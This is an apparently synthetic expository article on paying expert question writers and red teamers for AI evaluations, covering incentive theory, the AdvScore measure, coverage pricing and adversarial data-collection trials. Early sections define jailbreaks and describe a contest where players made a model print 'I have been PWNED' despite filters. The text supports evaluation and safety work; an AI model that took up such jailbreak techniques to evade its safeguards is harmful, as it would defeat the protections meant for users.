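# Designing payment schemes for expert evaluation writers and red teamers

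## What is bought and how it can be paid for

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and the universities and institutes that test them, buy much of their test material from people outside their staff. Most of these systems are language models, programs that answer written requests with text. The buyers pay subject experts, native speakers of many languages, security specialists and hobbyists to write hard questions, look for inputs on which a model fails, and report ways around its safeguards.

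The form of payment matters because the buyer often cannot tell, when paying, whether the work is good. A question with a wrong reference answer looks much like a question with a correct one, and a model can "fail" both. Yet when *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies in which paid crowd workers made decisions with help from AI, it found that most researchers set the amount by rule of thumb and gave no reason for it.

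### The products and the people who make them

An *item* is a question or task in an evaluation, together with its reference answer or scoring rule. A *benchmark* is a large set of items that buyers use as a standard test to compare models. An item has *validity* if its answer is right, its wording is clear, and failing it shows a lack of the ability it is meant to test. For example, "What is the speed limit on a country road?" is valid only if it names the country, because speed limits differ between countries.

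*INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of more than 220,000 exam questions in 91 languages. The paper gives speed limits as an example of facts that vary by country. The four leading commercial models tested scored 14.5 points lower on facts recorded mainly in local sources than on widely documented facts about a region. A buyer who wants *coverage*, meaning material that reaches the whole intended range of subjects, abilities or kinds of attack, therefore has to find people with that local knowledge. Expert writers also work under rules. *Thomson* (2026), a report on the continued training of advanced models, describes experts who wrote only in their own field, had to have a clear idea of the correct answer, and were told not to let a language model write the query.

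An *adversarial example* is an input written so that a particular model gets it wrong. Researchers and developers buy these examples to build harder tests and train better models. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) describes an early case in which changes too small for a person to notice made image classifiers label a picture as an ostrich. In text, a writer might ask which day comes two days after the day before Thursday. The answer is Friday. Writers often work with a *model in the loop*, meaning they see at once whether the model fails on a draft. If the writer miscounts and enters Saturday as the reference answer, the model's correct reply of "Friday" is recorded as a failure, and the buyer pays for the writer's mistake.

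The last product is a report of a fault. A *red teamer* tries to make an AI system fail or misbehave so that someone can fix the fault. Many red teamers look for *jailbreaks*, inputs that get a model to give help its safeguards are meant to block. A *universal jailbreak* is a single method that works across a whole set of forbidden questions. Inie and colleagues describe a public contest, HackAPrompt, that used a harmless version of the task, in which players had to make a model print the sentence "I have been PWNED" despite filters and other constraints.

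Developers want reports of other faults too. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw as any conditions or behaviour that allow a breach of a policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each accept reports on their own systems, while Mozilla and CERT, a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, accept reports on anyone's systems. A report that describes only the trick is of limited use to a developer, who also needs to know the model, its version, and how and from where the reporter accessed it.

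The people who do this work have varied backgrounds. The 28 red teamers whom Inie and colleagues interviewed in the winter of 2022–23 included research scientists, an artist, a penetration tester and an inventory worker at a cannabis farm. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 exercises with human attackers and 190 automated methods. The human attackers ranged from crowd workers to licensed professionals, and were drawn by anything from fixed payments and prize money to appeals to contribute to AI safety.

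### Forms of payment and who bears the risk

Some of this work produces no usable question or successful attack. A promising question may have two defensible answers, or a red teamer may spend a week attacking a well-defended model without finding a way in. The form of payment determines who bears the loss.

| Form of payment | What the buyer pays for | Who bears the loss when the work yields nothing |
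|---|---|---|
| Salary or hourly pay | Time | The buyer |
| Per-item fee | A fixed sum for each item delivered or accepted | The buyer if the fee falls due on delivery, the writer if on acceptance |
| Tiered fee | A per-item fee that rises with the judged difficulty or quality of the item | As for a per-item fee, and the writer also risks a low grade |
| Bonus for fooling a model | An extra sum when the model fails on the item | The writer for the bonus, the buyer for the basic fee |
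| Held-back fee | The part of a fee that falls due only after the item has passed an independent check | The writer for that part, the buyer for the rest |
| Prize pool | A fixed sum shared among the submissions ranked best, with nothing for the rest | The writers |
| Bounty | A published reward for whoever first reports a fault that meets stated rules | The reporter |
| Error bounty | A reward for finding mistakes in a dataset the buyer has already collected | The person who searches |

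Salaries and bounties are opposite extremes in who bears the risk of fruitless work. The buyer still pays a salaried red teamer for a week that turns up nothing, whereas a bounty hunter earns nothing for that week, and may earn nothing even for finding a real fault if somebody else reported it first. Prizes and bounties still leave the buyer with some uncertainty. A prize pool with no minimum standard pays out even when the best submissions are poor, and a buyer who offers a bounty cannot know in advance how many valid reports will arrive.

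People usually want higher average pay when that pay is uncertain. Suppose a month's work has a one-in-ten chance of winning a $10,000 bounty. The month is worth $1,000 on average, but nine times in ten it brings in nothing, and most people with rent to pay would accept rather less than $1,000 if it were certain. An employer can in most cases bear risk better than an employee, according to *Contract Theory* (2016), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' plain-language account of that year's economics prize. A laboratory that buys from hundreds of people can average out the bad weeks. *Contract Theory* adds that the harder it is to observe the effort behind a result, the less pay should depend on the result.

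Writers paid per item often still risk losing their fee. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, a buyer can reject finished work, and the worker then loses both the fee and some standing on the site. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015) measured the effect of this threat by having 1,000 workers proofread articles with 20 planted spelling mistakes. Among workers offered no bonus, those told that finding one mistake would guarantee their fee found 1.5 fewer mistakes than those given no guarantee. The possibility of rejection seems to motivate workers even without a bonus, and even when they have to guess the buyer's standard.

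### When pay follows only one part of the job

Suppose two people each write questions for a day. Writer A makes 4 sound questions, 2 of which beat the model. Writer B makes 10 hasty ones, 5 of which beat the model, but only 1 of those 5 has a correct and clear answer. The buyer wants questions that beat the model and are correct and clear, so A has produced 2 usable questions and B only 1.

| Payment rule | A earns | B earns | Buyer's cost per usable question from A | Buyer's cost per usable question from B |
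|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $50 per item | $200 | $500 | $100 | $500 |
| $200 per model failure | $400 | $1,000 | $200 | $1,000 |
| $400 per checked model failure | $800 | $400 | $400 | $400 |

A "checked" failure is one where an independent reader has found the answer correct and the wording clear. The $50 fee is the cheapest of these rules as long as writers keep working like A, but A could earn $500 a day instead of $200 by hurrying. Paying for model failures widens that gap in dollars and leaves the ratio at 2.5 to 1. Under the third rule, hurrying halves A's income.

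That rule also has drawbacks. Someone must be paid to read all 7 questions the model failed to find the 3 usable ones. A takes on more risk, and would earn nothing on a day when neither of the hard ideas worked. A also receives nothing for the 2 sound questions the model answered correctly, which a benchmark builder might well want for comparing weaker models.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the general argument that when a job has several parts and pay depends only on the part that is easy to measure, effort moves away from the others. Holmstrom and Milgrom pointed out that pay also directs people's attention, whereas economists had mostly treated it as a way to make people work harder. Their standard case is a factory that pays by the piece but cannot judge the pieces' quality well, so the workers make more pieces and worse ones. "Quantity is easy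 to measure, quality is harder," Holmstrom later said in remarks reported by MIT Sloan.

In their model, a worker divides attention between a part of the work that nobody can measure, which gets t₁, and a part that shows up in some signal x, which gets t₂. The buyer pays αx + β, where β is a fixed sum and α is the rate per unit of the signal. Attention to either part is equally burdensome, so only the total t₁ + t₂ matters to the worker. The worker will do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage alone, out of interest or habit.

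If α is above zero, the worker can raise their pay without extra effort by moving an hour from t₁ to t₂, so t₁ falls to zero. If the work is worthless without t₁, as a question with a wrong answer is, the buyer gets nothing for the money. With α at zero, the worker has no reason to prefer either part and will divide the hours as the buyer asks. The best contract for such work is therefore a fixed wage, even if the worker does not mind risk.

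Less extreme cases allow some incentive. If a buyer can measure the first task with some error and the second not at all, the best rate for the first is

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂ / C₂₂) / (1 + rσ₁² (C₁₁ − C₁₂² / C₂₂)).

B₁ and B₂ are what the buyer gains from a little more effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task becomes more tiring as the worker does more of it, and C₁₂ measures how much effort on one task makes the other harder. r is the worker's risk aversion, and σ₁² is the error in the measurement. If extra care over answers is worth twice as much to the buyer as extra hunting for failures, and C₁₂ is half of C₂₂, the numerator is zero and the buyer should pay nothing for failures as such. But if checking an answer thoroughly helps the writer find a harder question, C₁₂ is negative because work on one task makes the other easier, and a reward for failures does less harm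 or even some good.

Payment by results can therefore still make sense, depending on how well the buyer can measure everything else that matters. For test questions, an independent check can measure much of this, but it costs money. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that factories that pay by the piece often monitor quality closely. They also recommend splitting jobs, so that one worker does the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and another does the rest. A buyer could pay one person per failure found and another by the hour to check the answers. The tasks are harder to separate for questions than for factory work, because whoever writes a question also chooses its wording. The split protects the buyer only if the writer isn't paid for questions that fail the check.

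Evidence from ordinary workplaces partly supports the argument. In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) offered workers in Chinese factories extra pay for quantity and hired inspectors to secretly grade their output. Workers did trade quality for quantity, but the effect was statistically significant only among those whose basic pay was a flat rate. By contrast, *Performance Pay and Productivity* (Lazear, 2000) found that when the Safelite Glass Corporation moved its workers to piece rates, output per worker rose by 44 percent and profits also rose. That result may not carry over to evaluation writing, because a fitted car window is much easier to inspect than a question in organic chemistry.

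### Who takes part, and what they want besides money

Pay can improve a person's work only where more effort makes the work better. Ho and colleagues found that bonuses improved work on tasks of that kind and not on others. A bonus may encourage an item writer to check a source twice or reword an unclear sentence, but it won't teach them immunology before the deadline. Where quality depends on knowledge, a payment scheme affects it by influencing who applies.

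Lazear tested a theory that piece rates attract more able workers because they have the most to gain. For test questions, these are the workers who are best at producing whatever the buyer counts. A fee for each item, paid without checking its quality, should appeal to people like B, while a salary or a fee that depends on a quality check should appeal to people like A. Prizes and bounties favour people who can afford long periods without income, so they may exclude a doctor with a full clinic or a researcher in a poorer country. Those could be the people needed for coverage.

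Many contributors have reasons other than money for taking part. Romanou and colleagues let contributors choose between payment and co-authorship. Those who chose money earned $0.50 to $0.70 per exam question, with higher rates for larger batches, plus a bonus of 10 percent if the questions spanned more than two subjects and 5 percent if they did not. At those rates, 1,000 questions bring $715 if they cover three subjects and $682.50 if they cover one, before any extra for preparing the source text. The formula rewards quantity strongly and coverage a little, but not correctness, which native speakers review separately. Co-authorship can also create the multitask problem, because granting it for a set number of items rewards quantity just as a fee does.

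Money figures even less in red teamers' accounts of their own motives. Inie and colleagues concluded that curiosity and fun drove most of the activity they studied, followed by concern about harm. Their interviewees shared methods openly and were careful to credit one another. Researchers interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) mentioned gaps in existing techniques, the influence of their organisations and a wish to make models safer. Reputation can also lead to income later, because employers hire people with a record of good finds. A bounty that pays only the first reporter might make red teamers less willing to share half-finished ideas, though these interviews did not test that.

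Psychologists have long disputed whether payment drives out interest. People who are paid for a task they enjoyed may come to do it for the money, and then do less of it, or do it worse, if the pay is poor. Ho and colleagues cite an experiment in which students answered questions from intelligence tests. A large enough bonus improved their results, but a very small one led to worse results than no bonus. A meta-analysis of economics experiments by Irsova and co-authors found that financial incentives had only a weak effect on performance, even in the laboratory. *Intrinsic motivation and extrinsic incentives jointly predict performance* (Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford, 2014) combines four decades of research and separates quality of work from quantity. According to ScienceForWork's summary, interest in the task probably matters more when the work is complex or creative, and rewards tied strictly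 to output can weaken the link between interest and performance. Writing a good question is complex work, so a buyer who recruits people for their interest in the subject has some reason to keep rewards for quantity small.

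## Measuring correctness, difficulty and coverage so that they can be paid for

A fee that depends on quality needs a measure of quality that buyer and writer can both check. It is easiest to record whether a model answered the draft question correctly, but a count of the model's failures doesn't distinguish hard questions from questions that contain the writer's mistakes.

### Faulty questions among the failures

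As models improve, wrong reference answers account for a larger share of the questions they fail, even if writers are as careful as before. Suppose 50 of 1,000 drafts have a wrong reference answer. A model that answers 90 percent of the 950 sound questions correctly fails 95 of them. It also fails nearly all of the faulty 50, because its correct replies don't match the reference answers. Writers' errors therefore cause about a third of its roughly 145 failures. A better model that answers 98 percent of the sound questions correctly fails only 19 of them but still fails nearly all of the faulty 50, so writers' errors cause about 72 percent of its failures. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert questions chosen partly because models failed them, has had problems with wrong reference answers.

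Unclear wording has a similar effect. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024) report in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* that crowd workers in their early trials often wrote ambiguous or badly formed questions. The paper lists four faults for editors to look for: false statements, missing detail, matters of opinion, and questions with several acceptable answers. The colour of a flamingo's feathers, for instance, depends on the bird's age. Columbus's "most famous" ship is a matter of opinion, but a writer can repair the question by asking which of his ships supplied timbers for a fort in northern Haiti, since only one did.

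### AdvScore, step by step

Sung and colleagues built a measure called AdvScore on the idea that skilled people can answer a good adversarial question and models cannot. Calculating the score requires answers from a group of people and a group of models.

The calculation starts from item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the skill of each test taker and the properties of each question together. In the two-parameter version, the chance that test taker i answers question j correctly is

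p = σ(γⱼ(βᵢ − θⱼ)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here βᵢ is the test taker's skill and θⱼ is the question's difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance of a correct answer is 50 percent. The question's discrimination, γⱼ, is how steeply that chance rises with skill. If γⱼ is 3, a person whose skill is one unit above the difficulty has a 95 percent chance, and a person one unit below has a 5 percent chance. If γⱼ is 0.1, their chances are 52.5 and 47.5 percent, so the question is almost useless for telling who is better. A program looks for the values that best fit all the recorded answers, with people and models on the same scale of skill.

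The fit can distinguish an ambiguous question from a hard one even if the same share of people get each one right. "What is a capital of Georgia?" could mean Atlanta or Tbilisi, so if the reference answer gives only one of them, success depends largely on luck and the fit gives the question a γ near zero. "Who founded Tbilisi?" is hard but clear. The people who get it right would mostly be those who do well on other questions, so the fit gives it a high γ.

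Next comes the margin, the gap between skilled humans and skilled models:

μⱼ = σ(γⱼ(β_H − θⱼ)) − σ(γⱼ(β_M − θⱼ)).

β_H is the average skill of those people who are above the human average, and β_M is the same for models. With β_H at 1.0, β_M at 0.2, difficulty at 0.5 and γ at 2, the skilled people have a 73 percent chance and the skilled models 35 percent, so the margin is 0.38. The margin gives some protection against wrong reference answers, because people who know the right answer lose the mark too, and the gap closes. It fails where people share the writer's mistake. If a writer believes that Venus is on average the planet closest to Earth, many people will agree, a good model will reply "Mercury", and the faulty question will earn a large margin.

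AdvScore then divides the margin by 1 + δ, where δ measures disagreement among experts, defined as people more than one standard deviation above the average skill. δ is the mean deviation of the experts' estimated chances of answering correctly. If four experts have chances of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5, the average is 0.7, δ is 0.2, and the margin shrinks by a sixth.

This discount guards against ambiguity less well than intended. If skill makes no difference on a question, the formula gives every expert a chance near 50 percent, so δ is close to zero and the discount disappears. Such a question scores badly only because its margin is also close to zero. A clear question can also have a large δ if its difficulty falls in the middle of the experts' range. A buyer should therefore not confuse δ with the *expert disagreement rate*, which is the share of items whose reference answer independent experts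 do not accept after review. Measuring that rate requires people to read and judge the answers.

The last ingredient is a bonus for discrimination. Statisticians measure how much a question reveals about a test taker at a given level of skill by γ²p(1 − p), which is largest where the outcome is least certain. AdvScore adds this up over all levels of skill and converts the total to a number κ between 0 and 1. The total works out at γ itself, so κ = 1 − e^(−γ). A γ of 0.25 gives a κ of 0.22, and a γ of 3 gives 0.95. The whole formula is

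AdvScoreⱼ = μⱼ / (1 + δⱼ) × (1 + κⱼ).

The margin alone determines whether the score is positive. Because a mean deviation between probabilities cannot exceed 0.5, the bonus can at most double the margin, and the discount can remove at most a third of it.

A dataset's AdvScore is the average of its questions' scores. AdvQA, the set of trivia questions that Sung and colleagues collected, has an average margin of 0.17, disagreement of 0.08 and discrimination of 0.93. Dividing 0.17 by 1.08 and multiplying by 1.93 gives 0.30, while the published score is 0.31. A small gap is expected because the paper averages the scores of single questions and rounds the components.

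| Dataset | Contents | Margin μ | Disagreement δ | Discrimination κ | AdvScore |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AdvQA | Trivia by expert writers | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| TrickMe | Earlier quiz questions aimed at models | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| FM2 | Claims to judge true or false | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.22 | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle | General knowledge in two steps | −0.12 | 0.11 | 0.93 | −0.21 |

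Bamboogle separates stronger from weaker test takers as well as AdvQA does, but models do better on it than people. TrickMe was the most adversarial of the four datasets for the models of 2020, but its score then fell steeply. An adversarial score applies only to a particular group of models at a particular date, so a contract that bases payment on it must name both.

Sung and colleagues score a question that asks which compass direction appears in no US state's name. They give it a margin of 0.142, disagreement of 0.097 and discrimination of 0.760. Their formula yields 0.228 from these values, but the paper prints 0.250, the score without the discount for disagreement. Another question asks for the country with the world's largest desalination plant, and no person or model in the example answered it correctly. It scores −0.331, which Sung and colleagues attribute to ambiguity. But the score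 is low because the margin is negative, and the discount raises it from −0.380. A buyer who used the discount as a penalty would have to apply it differently to negative scores.

A question about the colour of the sky in Aivazovsky's painting *The Ninth Wave* is more troubling. The reference answer is orange, though the painted sky has several colours. Two-thirds of the people gave that answer, compared with 8 percent of the models. AdvScore reduces that gap to 0.188, which is still positive, so a rule that paid for every positive score would pay for this ambiguous question.

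### Paying writers by the score

Sung and colleagues used AdvScore to award prizes. They recruited five expert writers from the trivia community and explained how AdvScore would be used to rate their questions. The writers worked with several small models in the loop, in an interface that highlighted the words that most affected a model's answer. They produced 399 questions. The best-scoring writer received $500, the second $250 and the third $100.

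An expert editor then selected and corrected questions for eight tournaments between models and teams of trivia players. Each tournament began with 30 questions, and the players reported any that seemed faulty. AdvQA consists of the 182 questions that remained. If no question appeared in two tournaments, the players' reports led to the removal of about a quarter of the questions the editor had approved, even though the writers were experts and knew that clarity counted.

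The writers could see the replies of small models, but their prizes depended on a broader comparison with people and other models, so a question that exploited a quirk of one small model would earn little. This feature is worth copying. Averaging over a writer's set also removes the reward for volume, perhaps too strongly, since a writer can raise an average by submitting only a few favourite questions. Sung and colleagues limited this by requiring questions in ten subject categories. They did not test another payment rule on a second group of writers, so AdvQA's high score could owe as much to the choice of writers and the editing as to the prizes.

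The $850 in prizes comes to less than $5 for each question in the final set. Measuring the questions took 1,839 answers from 172 people, or about ten answers per question. Crowd workers received a little over $10 an hour, so if an answer takes two minutes, ten answers cost about $3.40. The same procedure would cost far more for specialist material. Ten chemists who each spend half an hour on a question at $100 an hour cost $500, not counting the writer's pay. Cheaper test takers would not solve the problem, because most would fail a good graduate-level question that some models can answer. The margin would then be negative, and the writer would lose the prize even though the question was good. For such material, a buyer will usually do better to have two or three experts check each answer.

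AdvScore suits a buyer who wants to find things that people can do and models cannot. A buyer who wants to compare strong models may not need people to outperform them, and could pay for how well each question distinguishes between models once an expert has confirmed the answer.

### Whether the question tests anything that matters

A question can be correct, clear and hard for models and still test the wrong thing. Researchers call the match between a score and the ability it is supposed to measure *construct validity*. One of AdvQA's high-scoring questions asks which play results from taking four away from a group that includes Barnard and Smith. These are two of the "Seven Sisters" colleges, so the answer is *Three Sisters*. Sung and colleagues classify the question under common sense and lifestyle. A model that misses it may just be bad at quiz wordplay, so a buyer paying for tests of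 common sense should check whether the question measures that.

*Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) argues that research on benchmark quality has split into two lines of work with little contact. One treats a benchmark as a measuring instrument, auditing its answers and checking whether its items reflect a coherent ability. The other studies how AI developers respond to being measured, for example by publishing only their good results or tuning a model to a test's format. The paper combines the two by judging each item on the effort it would induce in a developer who wants a higher score.

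They adapt Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of a job with several parts. The benchmark's designer now plays the employer, the developer plays the worker, and the weight of each item in the total score takes the place of pay. For a single item, the best weight is

v = xw / (x + rs).

w is the value to society of better performance on the item, and x measures how easily the developer can improve that performance. s is the random variation in the result, and r is the developer's aversion to risk. Suppose two items are equally valuable, with w and r both equal to 1. If the first has an x of 4 and an s of 1, its weight should be 0.8. If the second has an x of 1 and an s of 4, its weight should be 0.2, because a developer would put little money into a goal that is hard to reach and that a lucky or unlucky training run can obscure. With many items, the numbers become matrices that also record how training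 for one item helps with another.

Haupt and colleagues applied these ideas to OLMES, a collection of widely used multiple-choice tests. To estimate each item's value, they had a language model match it to types of work, then used a survey of 1,500 workers about the tasks they would like AI to do or help with. Few items, especially in the mathematics tests, matched work that people wanted improved. For about half of the items, the cheapest way to raise performance was to train on more worked examples. Only 14 percent responded best to more general training on text, so a plain average of all items pushes developers towards training on worked examples.

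Haupt and colleagues' result on noise matters for schemes that pay for model failures. They compared copies of a 410-million-parameter model that differed only in the random choices made during training. Results varied more on HellaSwag, PIQA and ARC-Challenge, three tests with adversarially constructed items, than on other tests in the collection. Questions chosen because one model got them wrong may therefore be less reliable for ranking other models. The copies were far smaller than current commercial models, so the size of the effect could be quite different today. The measure of value is also narrow because, as they note, it leaves out consumers, scientific users and safety.

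Their formula sets weights in a score, and they do not propose it as a way to pay writers. But a buyer could use the same reasoning to set fees, by asking what a developer would do to score well on a type of item and paying more if the buyer wants that done.

### Counting coverage

Coverage can only be measured across the whole collection. The buyer first needs a written specification, usually a grid with subjects along one side and abilities or methods of attack along the other. Counting the accepted items in each cell then shows the gaps. The grid has to be fairly coarse. AdvQA's ten subjects and ten tactics would make 100 cells, so its 182 questions would average fewer than two per cell.

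A long table of counts is awkward to compare over time. Ecologists face the same problem with species and often summarise the counts as an effective number of categories:

effective number = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²),

where each p is the share of items in one category. Ten equally full categories give 10. If nearly everything falls in one category, the result is close to 1.

The questions in AdvQA are spread more evenly across subjects than across tactics, the features that make a question hard for a model. The counts by subject run from 7 questions on art to 33 on history, and the effective number of subjects is 8.4 out of 10. The effective number of tactics is only 4.9 out of 10. Two tactics, combining familiar clues and reasoning in several steps, account for 107 of the 182 questions, while just 2 questions rely on negation. Sung and colleagues required writers to cover every subject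 and showed them their running totals on the screen, but imposed no such requirement for tactics. This was not an experiment, and some tactics may work better than others, but the figures suggest that writers spread their work over the categories that the buyer specifies and counts.

The effective number doesn't measure variety within a category. All 33 history questions could be about Rome. To detect repeats, a buyer can use a program that converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings is close to 1 for near-copies and lower for unrelated texts. The buyer compares each new item with every item already in the collection and asks a person to read the closest pairs.

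A person has to make the final decision because similar wording does not guarantee similar content. "What is a capital of Georgia?" resembles "What U.S. state has Atlanta as its capital?", but the two questions have different answers and different faults. Jailbreaks pose the opposite problem, because a red teamer can apply one trick to twenty forbidden subjects and produce twenty reports that the program treats as unrelated. For jailbreaks, it is safer to compare descriptions of the method that leave out the subject.

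All these measures depend on categories that the buyer already knows. For red teaming, the most important gap may be a kind of flaw that nobody has thought of. The Chao1 estimator, named after the statistician Anne Chao, gives a rough lower limit on the number of kinds in total, including those nobody has found:

total kinds ≥ kinds found + f₁² / (2f₂).

f₁ is the number of kinds found exactly once, and f₂ the number found exactly twice. The reasoning is that if many kinds have turned up only once, there are probably others that have not turned up at all.

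Suppose 60 valid reports describe 20 kinds of flaw, of which 8 appeared once, 4 appeared twice and the rest more often. The estimate of unseen kinds is 8² / (2 × 4) = 8, so there are probably at least 28 kinds, and the search has found at most about 71 percent of them. A related rule, from Alan Turing and I. J. Good, estimates the chance that the next report reveals a new kind as the number of kinds seen once divided by the number of reports, which here is 8/60, or 13 percent. At $500 per valid report, the next new kind would cost about $3,750, and the buyer can decide whether it is worth that.

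The estimate assumes that reports arrive independently, which is doubtful because Inie and colleagues found that red teamers share methods openly. When people copy each other, flaws that would have been found once are found several times, and the estimate comes out too low. Payment rules can make it too high, because people may stop reporting duplicates if they earn nothing. In the example, if only two of the second reports go missing, f₁ rises to 10 and f₂ falls to 2, and the estimate of unseen kinds jumps from 8 to 25. A buyer who wants to use Chao1 should make duplicates very easy to log, or ask red teamers to list every method that worked before showing them the known ones.

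### Turning coverage into prices

A flat fee encourages writers to stay with the subjects they find easiest. A similar problem occurs in *participatory sensing*, in which members of the public collect data with their phones. In *Survey of Incentive Mechanisms for Participatory Sensing*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2015) describe a system that paid one fixed price and collected redundant data because users covered overlapping areas. They suggest changing the offer in real time according to the location, accuracy and amount of data already collected.

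For test questions, this means paying most for an empty cell, less as it fills, and nothing for a duplicate. The rate at which the price falls matters. Imagine a writer who needs two hours for a history question and four for one on maritime law, where the buyer has nothing. At a flat $100, history pays $50 an hour and maritime law $25. If the buyer offers $240 for the first maritime question and takes off $20 for each one accepted, the third earns $200, no more per hour than history. The fourth earns less, and the writer goes back to history. A buyer who wants six questions should hold the price up for longer:

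| Items already accepted in the cell | Fee for the next one | Pay per hour if it takes four hours |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 to 3 | $240 | $60 |
| 4 or 5 | $200 | $50 |
| 6 to 9 | $100 | $25 |
| 10 or more | $0 | $0 |
| Any number, if the new item duplicates one already held | $0 | $0 |

The first six questions cost $1,360. They would have cost $600 at the flat fee, but this writer would not have written them for that. The same schedule would waste money on history, where writers would accept far less than $240. Buyers rarely know in advance which cells are costly, so they can start every cell at the same price and raise it each week for those that remain empty. Writers may then wait for a better offer, though they risk losing the cell to someone else.

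Writers also need to know the price before they begin. Gao and colleagues warn that contributors may leave if they learn their reward only after doing the work and find that equal effort earned different amounts. With a falling price, this could happen whenever two people work on the same cell. The buyer can avoid this by letting writers reserve a place in a cell for a week or two at the quoted price.

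Higher prices for some cells give writers a reason to misreport which cell an item belongs to. Participatory sensing has the same problem with false locations. *Incentive Mechanisms for Participatory Sensing* (Restuccia, Das and Payton, 2015) describes free phone apps that report any position on Earth, which people could use to collect rewards for places they never visited. Similarly, a question writer could add a ship to an ordinary contract problem and call it maritime law. The reviewer should therefore assign the cell, using definitions that the writer has seen. The reviewer must also confirm the answer before any coverage premium is due, because cells often stay empty when few people know the subject, and so few people can spot an error in it.

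### Evidence that payment can change coverage

In their survey, Restuccia and colleagues report a pilot study by Reddy and co-authors in which people photographed rubbish bins on a university campus to show what was being recycled. Small payments for each contribution brought in more photographs than a single lump sum did. The photographs were also better (in focus, with the bin clearly visible) and covered a wider range of places and times. The survey gives no figures for these differences.

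The result supports paying per item rather than a single fee for taking part, but it only partly applies to evaluation writing. Someone who takes more photographs while going about campus will tend to cover more places without trying, so the variety may have been a by-product of volume. A question writer, however, can produce fifty items in one narrow field. A blurred photograph is also much easier to spot than a wrong answer. Even for phone data, small payments are not always the best choice. *Crowdsensing in the Wild with Aliens and Micropayments* (2016) concludes from two user studies that a mobile game was a cost-effective way to cover an area evenly, while small payments suited urgent tasks and long-term personal data.

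Bird watching provides a closer test of prices that vary by cell. Volunteers report sightings to the eBird database, mostly from places near towns. In *Behavior Identification in Two-stage Games for Incentivizing Citizen Science Exploration*, Xue, Davies and colleagues offered extra points for visits to places in two New York counties from which eBird had no records. The points also counted towards a lottery for prizes such as binoculars. The researchers adjusted the points every week, using a model that predicted how people would trade the reward against distance, the expected number of species and their past habits. They kept to a few fixed reward levels, because people are used to those, and avoided large changes that might alienate volunteers.

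In the summer of 2015, 482 of the 2,522 observations from the two counties, or 19.1 percent, came from these previously empty places. Cortland, the less-visited county, received 202 observations, up from 87 in the same months of the previous two years combined. When Xue and colleagues added the new, more evenly spread data to models that predict where birds live, the prediction error fell from 0.44 to 0.30 on their scale for the ovenbird and from 0.51 to 0.38 for the wood thrush, but hardly changed for the house finch. The comparison is with earlier years, not with a similar group that received no points, so other changes in 2015 may have contributed.

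These volunteers already enjoyed bird watching, and the reward only had to change where they did it. Bird watchers can use the same skills in a different wood, but expert writers cannot easily change subjects. A premium on an empty cell therefore has to attract new people, and the buyer needs to advertise it where those people will see it.

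## Fees per item with a bonus for fooling a model

Researchers who collect adversarial questions often pay a small fixed fee for a batch and add a bonus for each question a model gets wrong. The writer reads a short passage or looks at a picture, types a question, marks the correct answer and sees the model's answer within seconds. If the model was right, the writer can try a different approach. Other workers later check some or all of the questions, and the researchers discard everything from writers who make too many mistakes.

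### A trial with random assignment

*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) tested the scheme on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The researchers randomly assigned writers to three groups. One tried to fool BERT and another tried to fool ELECTRA, two language models the researchers had trained to answer a question by picking out words from a passage. The third wrote questions without seeing a model. All three groups worked from the same 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article.

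Everyone earned $0.75 for five questions, which took two to three minutes in pilots, so the basic fee came to at least $15 an hour. Writers in the first two groups earned another $0.15 for each question that fooled their model, so they could double their pay. A separate group of workers checked about 20 percent of the questions. If at least a fifth of a writer's checked questions were faulty, the researchers threw out all of that writer's work. The project involved 984 workers, 741 of them writers. It produced over 150,000 question-answer pairs in seven months and cost about $50,000, including the pilots.

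Bonuses were a small part of that cost. Each group wrote roughly 50,000 questions, and the final datasets contain about 13,600 (27 percent) that fooled BERT and 17,500 (35 percent) that fooled ELECTRA. Bonuses on those questions come to about $4,700, compared with $22,500 in basic fees for the three groups. The actual bonus total may have been higher, because some discarded questions may also have earned bonuses.

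Kaushik and colleagues then trained models on three sets of questions of equal size. The first contained only questions that had fooled the target model. The second was a random sample of all the questions the same writers had produced, including those the model had answered correctly. The third came from the ordinary writers. The table covers the sets from the BERT part of the trial and shows how often RoBERTa, another language model, gave exactly the reference answer after training on each.

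| Test | Trained on questions that fooled BERT | Trained on a random sample from the same writers | Trained on ordinary questions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Earlier adversarial questions aimed at RoBERTa | 21.9% | 21.3% | 12.8% |
| DROP (many questions need arithmetic) | 34.1% | 38.1% | 24.4% |
| SQuAD (Wikipedia passages) | 60.0% | 65.4% | 66.4% |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 35.6% | 40.4% | 41.3% |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 37.0% | 43.3% | 47.0% |
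| SearchQA (quiz questions with web search results) | 15.3% | 17.0% | 24.9% |

Training on adversarial questions helped models answer other adversarial questions but usually hurt their performance on 12 varied outside datasets. When the researchers trained BERT instead of RoBERTa, ordinary questions gave significantly better results on 9 of the 12, by more than 10 points on 6. DROP was an exception, but its creators had also collected it adversarially.

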